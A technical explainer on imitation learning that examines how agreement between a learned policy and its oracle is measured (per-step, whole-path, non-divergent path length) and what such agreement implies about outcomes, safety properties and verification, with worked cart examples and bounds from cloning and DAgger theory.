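# Agreement with an oracle as evidence that a learned policy is faithful

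## What agreement with an oracle is meant to show

In imitation learning, a program learns to control something by copying another controller. The controller being copied is called the oracle (many papers write "expert" or "teacher"), and the program that copies it is the learner. An oracle can be a person driving a car, a planning program that searches through possible futures, or a large neural network. To decide whether to trust the learner, developers often compare its actions with the oracle's, state by state, and count the matches. They treat high agreement as evidence that the learner is faithful, meaning that it can stand in for the oracle. The strength of that evidence depends on which runs they counted and what they want to conclude from them.

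### States, actions and policies

A controller drives a small cart along a track. At each time step it chooses one action: accelerate, coast or brake. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the cart's position, its speed and whether something stands in its way. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The controller may observe less than the full state, for example when a dirty lens hides part of the track. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish, and the *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in it. For the cart, H is 100.

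Where a run begins and how the world responds to each action depend partly on chance, so one policy produces a distribution of trajectories, some much more likely than others. Training picks a policy from a limited set called a *policy class*, such as all decision trees of depth 12 or all settings of the weights in a given neural network.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set up imitation learning with a reward at each step that the learner never sees. The learner's task is to collect nearly as much reward as the oracle does. They stress that the oracle can be any policy, even a bad one.

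### Two ways to train the copy

Behavioural cloning is the simpler method. The oracle drives, somebody records n of its trajectories, and a training algorithm treats each recorded state as a question and the oracle's action there as the correct answer. In the most basic version the algorithm picks the policy in the class Π that gives the fewest wrong answers:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}$$

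Here $x_h^i$ is the state at step h of recorded run i, $a_h^i$ is the oracle's action in that state, and the term in braces is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Every mismatch counts the same, whether it leads to a slightly slower run or a wreck. Nobody needs the oracle after the recording, which helps explain why the method remains so common.

A cloned learner trains only on situations the oracle reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current learner acts, the oracle supplies the action it would have chosen at each state the learner reached, and the algorithm fits a new learner to all the data collected so far. The developers keep the version that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues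 tried this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human as oracle. Extra laps of human driving did not make the cloned driver fall off the track less often, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. The DAgger learner, with about one lap of new data per round, never fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planner that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck when it was pressed against one. DAgger requires an oracle that can answer questions on demand. Foster and colleagues also argue that theorists had overstated its advantage over cloning, at least where the policy class contains the oracle.

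### Why anyone copies a controller they already have

An oracle may be too slow to control a system in real time. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) simulated a chemical reactor that a controller has to hold at an unstable operating point by adjusting the coolant flow. Their oracle used model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem over the predicted future at every step. It took 0.71 seconds on average to compute an action, while each step lasted 0.1 seconds. They trained a small neural network on 1.6 million of the oracle's actions, and the network computed an action in 3 milliseconds.

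Other oracles are fast enough but too opaque to verify. A deep neural network may play a game flawlessly in every trial, yet nobody can prove in reasonable time that it always will. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copied such networks into decision trees, which are nested series of simple tests on the state. Each tree had fewer than 1,000 nodes, small enough for standard solvers to check against a precise statement such as "the paddle never misses the ball".

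In a third kind of case, the oracle uses information that will be unavailable at deployment. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained an oracle for the four-legged robot ANYmal in a simulator and gave it the exact height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. The robot's sensors cannot measure these reliably in mud or snow. Lee and colleagues gave the learner only a history of readings from the joints and an inertial sensor, and trained it with DAgger to reproduce the oracle's actions. Training the same network directly by trial and error had failed. The learner then controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, without a failure.

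The idea came from *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), in which a driving oracle that saw the positions of all the traffic trained a learner that had only vision. It has since spread widely in legged robotics, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). A later humanoid project, *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), continues training the learner by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) after the imitation stage. Imitation gives the learner a starting point, but after that it is no longer meant to match the oracle, so a low agreement score at the end of training would not count against it.

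### Three things "faithful" can mean

In the cart example, an oracle and a learner each choose actions for runs of 100 steps. In 1 run in 1,000, an obstacle appears on the track at step 51, and the oracle brakes but the learner does not. They choose the same action in every other situation. The example doesn't specify how bad the collision is, because that doesn't affect the number of matching actions.

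Whether the learner is faithful depends on what "faithful" means. If it means *same actions*, the learner must choose what the oracle would choose at every state that can arise, or come within a stated tolerance where actions are continuous quantities such as coolant flow. The cart's learner fails this standard at only one kind of state. If it means *same outcomes*, the learner's runs must turn out as well as the oracle's, usually on average, and the verdict depends on how heavily a collision counts. If it means *same safety properties*, the learner must never break a rule that the oracle never breaks. The cart's learner fails this standard however rare the obstacle is, because it can hit one and the oracle never does.

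Exact agreement would settle all of this together. Two policies that choose the same action in every state they can reach, in the same world and from the same starting conditions, produce the same distribution of trajectories, and so the same outcomes and the same accidents. The trouble starts with agreement that is slightly less than complete, or that somebody has observed only on a sample. At that point the meanings come apart, in both directions. A learner that braked one step later than the oracle and still stopped in time would lose a little on actions and nothing on safety. Bastani and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which the policy with fewer disagreements earns far less reward than its rival. Their tree for a toy version of the game Pong earned perfect reward in play, and yet the solver found a situation in which it would let the ball through. (A slightly longer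 paddle cured the fault.)

Papers do not always distinguish these meanings. Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, use "fidelity" for both similar rewards, which they label performance, and similar decisions, which they label accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, reserve the word for matching the oracle's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

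### Copying the oracle's mistakes

That separation matters because a faithful copy also reproduces the oracle's errors. If neither of the cart's controllers braked for the obstacle, they would agree completely and both would hit it every time. Stanton and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, noting that a learner that matched its oracle perfectly could never outperform it. In their setting, the learner copies labels instead of actions, and there are no trajectories.

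They also observed the effect directly by copying a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories into a second, identically designed network, gradually adding artificial images to the training data. As they added images, agreement between the two networks rose, but the learner's accuracy on new photographs fell. The learner had started out more accurate than its oracle, and copying the oracle more closely removed that advantage. When the oracle was instead a committee of three networks, which was clearly better than a single network, the learner's accuracy rose slightly as agreement rose. More agreement is therefore an improvement when the oracle is better than the learner would otherwise have been, and researchers have to establish that by other means.

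Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports no statistically significant correlation between how closely learners agreed with their oracles and how well they performed. Its measures of agreement are based on the answers' wording and sentence similarity. Two models can give the same correct answer in different words, so the choice of measures may partly explain the weak correlation.

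### Approving the learner, or learning about the oracle

Developers use agreement in two different ways. One is to approve the learner as a replacement for the oracle. For the reactor, Hertneck and colleagues design the oracle to tolerate small errors in the coolant flow, and accept the network if its errors stay within that margin. The network then replaces the slow controller. The walking robot also needs a replacement, since its oracle can run only in the simulator.

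The other use is to verify the learner and conclude something about the oracle. Here the opaque network is the controller that will go into service, and the decision tree is a readable model of it. Abdelzad and colleagues, who have this use in mind, object that earlier work proved properties of trees without examining how closely the trees followed the networks. Without knowing that, we cannot treat a proof about the tree as a proof about the network. Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem to the extent that the tree itself goes into service, because the proof is then about the controller in use.

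A learner that departs from the oracle and does better is acceptable as a replacement, but not as a way to learn about the oracle, because a departure in either direction means that the proof describes a different controller. In the cart example, a solver that examined the learner would report a collision that the oracle never has, a false alarm that wastes only time. If the roles were exchanged, so that the learner braked at step 51 and the oracle did not, the solver would certify the learner as free of collisions, the developers would put the oracle on the track, and the oracle would drive into the obstacle. The agreement figure is the same in both cases because it counts matches, regardless of which controller braked.

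### The chain of inference

Either use starts from a finite set of test runs and ends with a claim about controllers at work. Four statements lie along the way, and each needs its own support:

1. *Sampled agreement.* Learner and oracle chose the same actions in the runs that somebody recorded. For the cart, those runs may or may not include one with an obstacle.
2. *Agreement over the whole distribution.* They would also agree across all the runs that the same test conditions can produce, in proportion to how often each occurs. The cart's learner does so almost everywhere, and "almost" has to be put into numbers.
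3. *Matching outcomes.* Because the actions agree to that degree, the runs turn out equally well. This requires knowing what a missed brake costs and what the learner does afterwards.
4. *Matching behaviour in deployment.* The match survives outside the test, on a track where obstacles may be more frequent than 1 run in 1,000 or may appear at some step other than the 51st.

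## How agreement is measured

The chain of reasoning starts with the claim that the learner and the oracle chose the same actions in recorded runs. There are several ways to measure this agreement, and the same learner can score 99% on one and close to zero on another.

### Steps, runs, and steps before the first mismatch

Write π for the learner, π* for the oracle and $s_1, \dots, s_H$ for the states in one run. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the two policies choose the same action at $s_t$, and 0 if they don't. Then

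$$A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} m_t\Big], \qquad W = \Pr[m_1 = \dots = m_H = 1], \qquad L = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\ \prod_{n=1}^{t} m_n$$

A is *per-step agreement*, the expected share of steps at which the policies match. W is *whole-path agreement*, the probability that they match at every step of a run. L is the *non-divergent path length* (NPL) of a single run. The product inside L is 1 until the first mismatch and 0 from then on, so the sum counts the steps before that mismatch.

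Suppose the only mismatch in a 100-step run comes at step 3. Per-step agreement is then 99%, and NPL is 2. The 97 later matches count towards the 99%, but they are no evidence about the sequence the learner would produce on its own, because it would have left the oracle's path at step 3 and might never have seen those states. Abdelzad and colleagues introduced NPL for this reason. They wanted to prove statements about short sequences of states, for example that a balanced pole stays within 10 degrees of upright for the first 100 steps.

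For the cart, 1,000 runs contain 100,000 steps and, on average, one mismatch, so per-step agreement is 99.999%. That mismatch affects one run, so whole-path agreement is 99.9%. The NPL is 50 in that run and 100 in the other 999, so its mean is 99.95.

These figures lie close together because the cart's learner errs so rarely. At 99% per step they can lie far apart, depending on where the mismatches fall:

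| Pattern of mismatches over 100-step runs | Per-step agreement | Whole-path agreement | Mean NPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 3 of every run | 99% | 0% | 2 |
| At step 100 of every run | 99% | 0% | 99 |
| At every step of 1 run in 100 | 99% | 99% | 99 |
| 1% chance at each step, independently | 99% | 36.6% | 62.8 |

For runs of fixed length, two inequalities limit the spread:

$$1 - H(1-A)\ \le\ W\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{H}\ \le\ A$$

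The left-hand bound holds because a run that fails to match contains at least one mismatched step. When per-step agreement A is 99% and the number of steps H is 100, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative. Guaranteeing 99% whole-path agreement over 100 steps from the per-step figure alone requires per-step agreement of at least 99.99%.

Mismatches in real systems can be spread very unevenly. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a base model with a reasoning model on mathematics problems and finds that a tiny fraction of tokens accounts for most of the disagreement between them. The last row of the table assumes independent errors, which would be unrealistic for such a pair.

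### Whose runs to test on

The formulas don't specify which policy generated the states. Recorded runs of the oracle are the easiest source, because they already contain the oracle's actions and the developers only have to compute the learner's. Testing on the learner's runs requires computing the oracle's action in each state the learner reached, which can take a long time. For example, the slow reactor controller of Hertneck and colleagues would need almost 20 hours to label 100,000 states.

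Per-step agreement can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured along the oracle's run or the learner's. For example, a delivery robot might reach a fork at step 3 of a 100-step run, where the oracle turns left and the learner turns right. On the left-hand road, both would drive straight on at every remaining step, so they agree on 99% of steps along the oracle's run. On the right-hand road, the oracle would stop at every step while the learner keeps driving, so they agree only at steps 1 and 2 of the learner's run, or 2% of steps.

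The NPL is 2 on either road. Abdelzad and colleagues prove that this is general: for two deterministic policies, the expected NPL is the same whichever of them generates the runs. The proof is short. Take any sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_t$ along which the policies agree. If the oracle is driving, the sequence occurs with probability

$$d(s_1)\prod_{n=1}^{t-1} P\big(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, \pi^*(s_n)\big)$$

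where d is the distribution of starting states and P describes how the world responds to an action. Now let the learner drive. Since π and π* choose the same action at every state in the sequence, no factor changes. Adding up all such sequences shows that the probability of an NPL of at least t is the same under both policies, for every t. The expected NPL is the sum of those probabilities over t, so it is the same too. Runs that end early cause no difficulty, because whether a run has ended by a given step depends only on what has happened up to then.

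The argument also covers whole-path agreement, the probability that the NPL equals the length of the run. Recorded oracle runs are therefore enough to estimate both quantities for the learner's own runs without querying the oracle again. They are not enough to estimate per-step agreement on the learner's runs, because that depends on what happens after the first mismatch.

Some tests use states in different proportions from those either policy would encounter in ordinary runs. Where feasible, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the controllers at points on a grid covering the whole state space, which can include states that neither controller ever reaches. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) recorded only moments when at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit,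 so their agreement figures leave out quieter periods.

Even a single oracle can yield two sets of weights for the states. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) copied a neural network into a Prolog program, a list of logical rules that a computer can execute. The network picks actions at random according to its probabilities, while the program copies a deterministic version that always takes the most probable action. The two versions of the network visit states with different frequencies, so the program has two disagreement rates. Garrido-Merchán reports both, computed exactly instead of by sampling because the task has only 16,944 reachable states.

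### An algorithm that trains for longer agreement

Ordinary cloning minimises mismatches wherever they fall in a run. Abdelzad and colleagues wanted decision trees that postpone the first mismatch, and designed Non-Divergent Imitation (NDI) to produce them. It keeps a store of oracle runs and works in rounds:

1. Add 25 new runs to the store, each consisting of only a starting state and the oracle's action there.
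2. Go through every stored run from the beginning and compare the oracle's actions with those of the tree from the previous round. Stop at the first mismatch. If a stored run ends before a mismatch occurs, let the oracle continue it until one does or the task ends.
3. Put every step up to and including the mismatch into the training set, and leave out everything after it.
4. Train a new tree on that set.

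In the first round there is no previous tree, so the oracle takes its place. Because the oracle's agreement with itself is perfect, the first tree trains on 25 complete runs, as in ordinary cloning. Trimming begins in the second round. After the last round, the algorithm estimates each tree's expected NPL from fresh runs, keeps the better half, doubles the number of runs per tree and repeats until one tree is left.

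Step 3 includes the mismatch because it is the one step in the trimmed run that the last tree got wrong. Without it, the training set would contain only states where that tree already matched the oracle, and the next tree would have nothing new to learn from them. When Abdelzad and colleagues left the extra step out, the expected NPL was much lower, and they suspect this was because the training set grew too slowly. Adding many more steps would bring back the problem with cloning, since the tree would use its limited branches on states beyond the point where it leaves the path. One step is the smallest extension, and Abdelzad and colleagues note in their conference slides that it doesn't distort the score of the tree that made the mistake, because a mismatch adds zero to the count of matches. They do not prove that the rounds converge on the best tree.

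### Early mismatches in CartPole, MountainCar and Pong

The case for NDI began with a comparison on CartPole, a task of keeping a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The oracle was a deep Q-network, a neural network that scores each action and picks the highest-scoring one. Abdelzad and colleagues trained decision trees on equal amounts of data using DAgger, VIPER (Bastani and colleagues' extension of DAgger for extracting trees), ordinary cloning, and cloning on only the first 40 steps of each run. They measured the share of mismatches up to each step, using 10 trees per method and 10,000 runs.

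DAgger and VIPER did much worse than cloning, and their error had pronounced peaks before step 20. Cloning on the first 40 steps did best early in the run. DAgger probably did worse because it uses part of its data on recovery from the learner's mistakes, which does little to keep the learner on the oracle's path. The result does not show that the DAgger trees were worse at balancing the pole.

That result also comes from only one task. For the main experiments, Abdelzad and colleagues treated the weakness of DAgger and VIPER as established and compared NDI only with cloning. They used CartPole, MountainCar (in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley) and the video game Pong. They repeated each experiment 50 times, with 40 rounds of 25 new runs. Trees could be up to 12 levels deep, or 5 for MountainCar. In every round, the cloned tree received as many state–action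 pairs as the NDI tree, but its pairs came from complete runs. They estimated expected NPL from 10,000 fresh runs, or 20,000 for Pong.

NDI reached a higher expected NPL than cloning in all three tasks, usually with smaller trees. The gap was narrowest in CartPole, where cloning also improved from round to round. In MountainCar, cloned trees kept growing while their NPL fell, so extra data from complete runs made them worse on this measure. The gap was widest in Pong, where the NPL of cloned trees dropped to near zero while that of NDI trees was still rising after 40 rounds.

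Pong runs last about 1,600 steps, yet in the second round the 50 stored runs supplied only about 133 training pairs. That implies that the first tree, trained on complete runs, had matched the oracle for fewer than two steps on average before diverging. This was partly because the trees received seven numbers instead of the screen images, which limits how closely any tree can follow the oracle. Abdelzad and colleagues point out that a tree can still learn to play Pong adequately from those numbers, so an NPL near zero is compatible with decent play. The experiments compared NPL, tree size and data use but not reward, so they do not establish that the NDI trees were better controllers.

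### Actions that are quantities, and policies that are random

For continuous actions, developers can choose a tolerance ε and count a match whenever the actions differ by no more than ε. Otherwise, two controllers that set a coolant flow to 3.100 and 3.101 would disagree at every step. All three measures then work as before, but the proof about NPL does not carry over, because controllers that differ by less than ε at each step still reach slightly different states, and the differences can build up. Developers also need to justify their choice of ε based on the system, for example by using the error margin that Hertneck and colleagues built into their oracle.

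An average error is easier to compute but harder to interpret. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied an oracle, a neural network that balances a pendulum, into a decision tree of depth 7. They compared the two controllers' forces on the same recorded states, using mean squared error and R² (the share of the variation in the oracle's forces that the tree reproduces). The forces matched closely, and the tree kept the pendulum up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. But when the tree ran on its own, it rapidly switched the direction of the force where the network had pushed smoothly. Such switching wears out machinery, and an average over separate recorded states does not reveal it.

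Random policies need a different comparison altogether. Two identical policies that each accelerate with probability one half and brake otherwise will choose the same action only half the time. The usual solution is to compare the probabilities instead of the sampled actions, for example by total variation distance or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

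Total variation runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. KL divergence has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if the learner assigns zero probability to an action that the oracle sometimes takes. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), which covers games where good play must be partly random, uses twice the total variation distance and adds the gap in expected value.

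Comparing only the most probable actions is simpler but can hide differences. *LightReasoner* (2025) measures the KL divergence between a stronger and a weaker language model. The divergence averaged 1.99 where the models' most probable tokens differed and 0.166 where they matched, but it was above 0.4 in 10% of the matching cases.

When the oracle is random, any score based on its recorded actions also has a ceiling below 100%. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) copies a language-model agent that makes buying decisions, and samples the agent 20 times in each situation to estimate its probabilities. A predictor that always named the agent's most frequent action would have matched 95% of its decisions in one experimental condition and 84% in the other. These ceilings are slightly too high, because the same 20 samples were used both to find the most frequent action and to score it. To account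 for the agent's randomness, the paper divides the learner's accuracy by a measure of how well the agent reproduces its own decisions. On that scale, a learner that always gave the same answer would still score 53% and 64%, so readers also need this baseline to interpret a score.

### Disagreement that does no harm

A robot that has to reach the far corner of an empty room can go up and then right, or right and then up. If the oracle takes one route and the learner takes the other, they disagree at the first step but arrive at the same time. Garrido-Merchán's definition of the oracle's action breaks ties by a fixed order, so a learner that picks the other of two equally probable actions counts as wrong. The loss from a mismatch depends on how much worse the learner's action is than the oracle's in that state, and it can be zero.

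The largest count of such cases comes from language models. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, at each point in 7.6 million tokens the large model had written. The small model chose a different token 10.8% of the time. For each difference, the large model continued the sentence from both versions, and a third model judged whether the meaning or the reasoning had changed. It had changed for 4.9% of all tokens, so more than half the disagreements were neutral, like "let us" for "let's".

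The judge was a language model and read only to the end of the sentence, so some neutral verdicts may be wrong. To check them, Fu and colleagues took 17 competition problems that the large model had solved and let the small model write everything except the tokens where the difference mattered. The small model reached the right answer on 16 of them, with the large model supplying only 3% of the tokens. The sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the neutral differences were harmless.

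NPL does not account for this. If the output begins with "let us" instead of "let's", the NPL is close to zero however well the rest matches. The same strictness is wasteful in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. Fu and colleagues explain that the system discards everything in the draft after the first mismatch, even when that mismatch would have made no difference.

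The size of a disagreement does not reliably separate harmless cases from harmful ones. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 200 points at which a learner had made an error in a mathematics problem. For each point, they compared how well the oracle did when it continued from the error with the results of removing the error and trying again. In 65 cases, the oracle could usually still repair the solution. In 34, it rarely or never could, although starting again from before the error usually worked. The other 101 were unclear. Both kinds of error appeared at every level of disagreement, from the lowest fifth to the highest, and the level of disagreement predicted which option would work better less accurately than guessing.

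*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorts a learner's tokens by whether the learner disagreed strongly with the oracle and whether the finished answer was right. Tokens with little disagreement in wrong answers made up 67.84% of the total. This share was bound to be large because most tokens showed little disagreement and most came from wrong answers. Strong disagreement at a single token was a weak sign of failure, since 79% of such tokens came from wrong answers, compared with 73% of the others.

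### What recent papers report

Per-step agreement, often called "fidelity", remains the usual measure for controllers. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, report 97.9% agreement on 20,000 held-out state–action pairs for a team of drones. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, report the share of states in which simple copies of game-playing networks match the originals. Their copy with 82.9% agreement played Ms. Pac-Man poorly, while one with 54.7% agreement did better than its oracle at Road Runner.

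Several papers also measure performance, which helps readers interpret agreement figures. The decision tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds matched the oracle's first choice among 219 actions in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%. A larger random forest matched the first choice in only 63.3%. In simulation the two copies performed almost identically. Each kept the power grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the oracle. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the oracle, which had not finished learning, sometimes picked poor actions at random, and that the copies avoided this by always making the same choice in the same state. The 15-point gap in agreement between the copies made no visible difference to their performance, and a reader could not have predicted from either copy's agreement score that it would outlast the oracle.

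For language models, agreement is more often measured per token or per whole answer. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports whether an observer can tell the learner's text from the oracle's and, separately, whether the two models' answers receive the same safety-relevant label. The labels can match even when an observer can tell the texts apart.

Whole-path agreement is rarely reported, and appears where a task has an exact correct procedure. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts discrete controllers from neural networks trained on tasks such as binary addition and multiplication, and compares each controller with its oracle on 100 inputs of length 100. On every task, all 100 runs matched the oracle at every step and did not stop early. Most other developers could report the same measure with little extra work. They already have the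 oracle's runs, and would only need to store the run and step number with each state–action pair, because an NPL can't be calculated without the order of the pairs.

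## From matching actions to matching outcomes

Whole-path agreement limits how differently two controllers' runs can turn out, whatever the task and however serious a mistake is. Per-step agreement gives a much weaker limit. For continuous actions, neither measure helps much unless developers also know how the system responds to small errors.

### The first-disagreement bound

Take any event that the steps of a run decide, such as a collision or a missed deadline, and call it E. Let D be the event that learner and oracle disagree at least once in the run. D has probability 1 − W, whichever of them is in control. With the learner in control, the probability of E splits into two parts, and it splits in the same way for the oracle:

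$$\Pr_{\pi}[E] = \Pr_{\pi}[E \text{ and not } D] + \Pr_{\pi}[E \text{ and } D]$$

The first part is the same for both controllers, because a run without any disagreement is equally likely under either. The second part lies between 0 and 1 − W for both. Subtracting the oracle's version from the learner's leaves

$$\big|\Pr_{\pi}[E] - \Pr_{\pi^*}[E]\big| \le 1 - W$$

The same subtraction works for rewards. If the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected total is at most R(1 − W) below the oracle's. When the policies are random, the total variation distance between their distributions over whole runs replaces 1 − W.

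For the cart, 1 − W is 0.1%. The oracle never collides and the learner collides in 0.1% of runs, so the gap equals the bound, and no bound based on W alone could be smaller. The bound covers the worst case, in which every run with a disagreement goes as badly as possible. If the cart's learner had braked one step late and still stopped in time, the bound would still have been 0.1%, but the real gap would have been zero.

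The bound also limits the difference between two probabilities, which can be small even when their ratio is enormous. If the learner and the oracle agree on the whole path in 99.9% of runs, the oracle could collide once in a million runs and the learner about once in a thousand.

When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the timing of the first disagreement also matters. Both controllers collect the same reward before it, and the learner can lose at most 1 at each step from then on, so the expected loss is at most H minus the expected NPL. If the only mismatch in every 100-step run comes at step 3, the learner may lose up to 98, compared with at most 1 if it comes at step 100, although A and W are the same in both cases.

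### What a per-step rate is worth

Write e for the disagreement rate, 1 − A. By the inequality between A and W in the previous section, 1 − W is at most H times e, so a paper that reports only per-step agreement supports these weaker bounds:

$$\big|\Pr_{\pi}[E] - \Pr_{\pi^*}[E]\big| \le He, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le RHe$$

where J is the expected total reward. With e = 1% and H = 100, the first bound is 100%, which says nothing. If the errors were independent, the whole-path agreement of about 37% calculated earlier would limit the gap to 63%, but the per-step rate doesn't reveal whether they are.

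If each step is worth up to 1, R equals H and the loss bound becomes H²e. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that cloning has a guarantee of this quadratic form and attributed it to *compounding error*, meaning that the learner's mistakes change which states it reaches later, where it may make more mistakes.

Their three-state example, presented in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018), shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Every run starts in state s0. The oracle chooses action a1 there, moves to s1, and chooses a2 for the rest of the run at zero cost. The learner does the same, except that with probability He it takes the wrong action at s0 and lands in s2. There it keeps choosing a2 where the oracle would choose a1, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The oracle never visits s2, so its recordings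 contain no example of what to do there.

With H = 100 and e = 0.1%, the learner goes wrong at s0 in 10% of runs. Since s0 accounts for only one step in a hundred of the oracle's runs, the per-step disagreement on those runs is 0.1%, which most developers would accept. But each bad run has a cost of 100, so the expected cost is 10, which equals H²e. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 0.1.

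Errors can accumulate even when the learner is able to recover. Sokolov also describes a program that assigns one of two labels to each item in a sequence, relying on the label it gave the previous item. Suppose the correct label is the same for every item, the program gets the first one right, and it switches labels by mistake with probability 1% at each later item. After a mistake, every label is wrong until another mistake switches it back. Sokolov's formula gives an expected total of about 29 wrong labels among the next 100. A developer who tested the program by always supplying the correct previous label would expect only one.

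### Recoverability and DAgger

A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane can steer back and lose very little. A driver who goes over a cliff cannot. *Recoverability* puts a number on this difference. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step h onwards if the controller takes action a in state s and the oracle makes every later choice. The task is recoverable with constant μ if

$$Q_h(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q_h(s, a) \le \mu$$

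for every state, action and step. One wrong action then costs at most μ, provided the oracle takes over immediately afterwards.

The learner's loss follows from replacing the oracle one step at a time. Imagine a series of hybrid controllers. Hybrid k lets the learner act for the first k steps and the oracle for the rest, so hybrid 0 is the oracle and hybrid H is the learner. Hybrids k − 1 and k differ only in who acts at step k. The learner has driven up to that point and the oracle finishes the run, so the change costs at most μ times the probability that they disagree at step k. Adding up all H changes gives

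$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \mu H e_L$$

where $e_L$ is the disagreement rate on the learner's own runs. With R = 100, H = 100, μ = 2 and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the bound is 0.2, compared with 10 from the general formula.

DAgger benefits because it trains on the learner's own runs to reduce $e_L$. Cloning trains on the oracle's runs, where the disagreement rate can be low even when it is high on the learner's. In the three-state example, the learner disagrees with the oracle at every step in 10% of its runs, so $e_L$ is 10%, a hundred times the recorded rate. Suppose the oracle's action at s2 leads back to s1. DAgger's next round would include visits to s2, the oracle would label them with a1, and a learner trained on those labels would return to s1 after a single detour.

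Without recoverability, this advantage can disappear. If the cart fails to brake and hits the obstacle at step 51, an oracle that takes over at step 52 cannot undo the collision. μ is then as large as the damage from a collision, and the DAgger bound is no better than the general one. Li and Zhang (2024) similarly conclude that, without a recoverability assumption, a version of DAgger that picks one of its learners at the start of each run and keeps it throughout only matches the performance of cloning.

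### A guarantee that does not worsen with the horizon

The quadratic bound led many theorists to regard cloning as unsuitable for long tasks. Foster and colleagues dispute this. They analyse cloning with the *log loss*, the standard training objective for language models, which chooses the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all the oracle's actions in recorded run i. The algorithm therefore looks for the policy that makes the complete runs most probable, and treats each run as a single observation. For a deterministic oracle and a finite policy class Π, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

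$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le C\, R\, \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where C is a fixed constant and n is the number of recorded runs. The horizon doesn't appear. Their proof controls the Hellinger distance, a relative of total variation distance, between the two policies' distributions over whole runs, and then uses the fact that controllers with similar runs earn similar rewards.

This is consistent with the three-state example, which fixes the per-step rate e and allows all the error to fall on s0. But 1,000 recorded runs contain 1,000 visits to s0, and the oracle chooses a1 every time. A learner that chose a1 there with probability 90% would assign those choices a probability of $0.9^{1000}$, less than 1 in $10^{45}$. If the policy class contains the oracle, which assigns them probability 1, minimizing log loss will never select such a learner. The example shows how little we can infer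 about a given learner from its per-step score, but not that good training on n complete runs would produce the learner it describes.

The result rests on three assumptions. The oracle must be realizable, meaning that it belongs to the learner's policy class. The algorithm must minimise the log loss over that class, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. And the total reward must stay below R as runs get longer. If the reward can be as high as 1 per step, R equals H and the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the horizon, though no longer to its square. The size of the policy class can also make the bound depend on the horizon, because log|Π| grows with H if the learner uses a separate rule for every step instead of one rule throughout.

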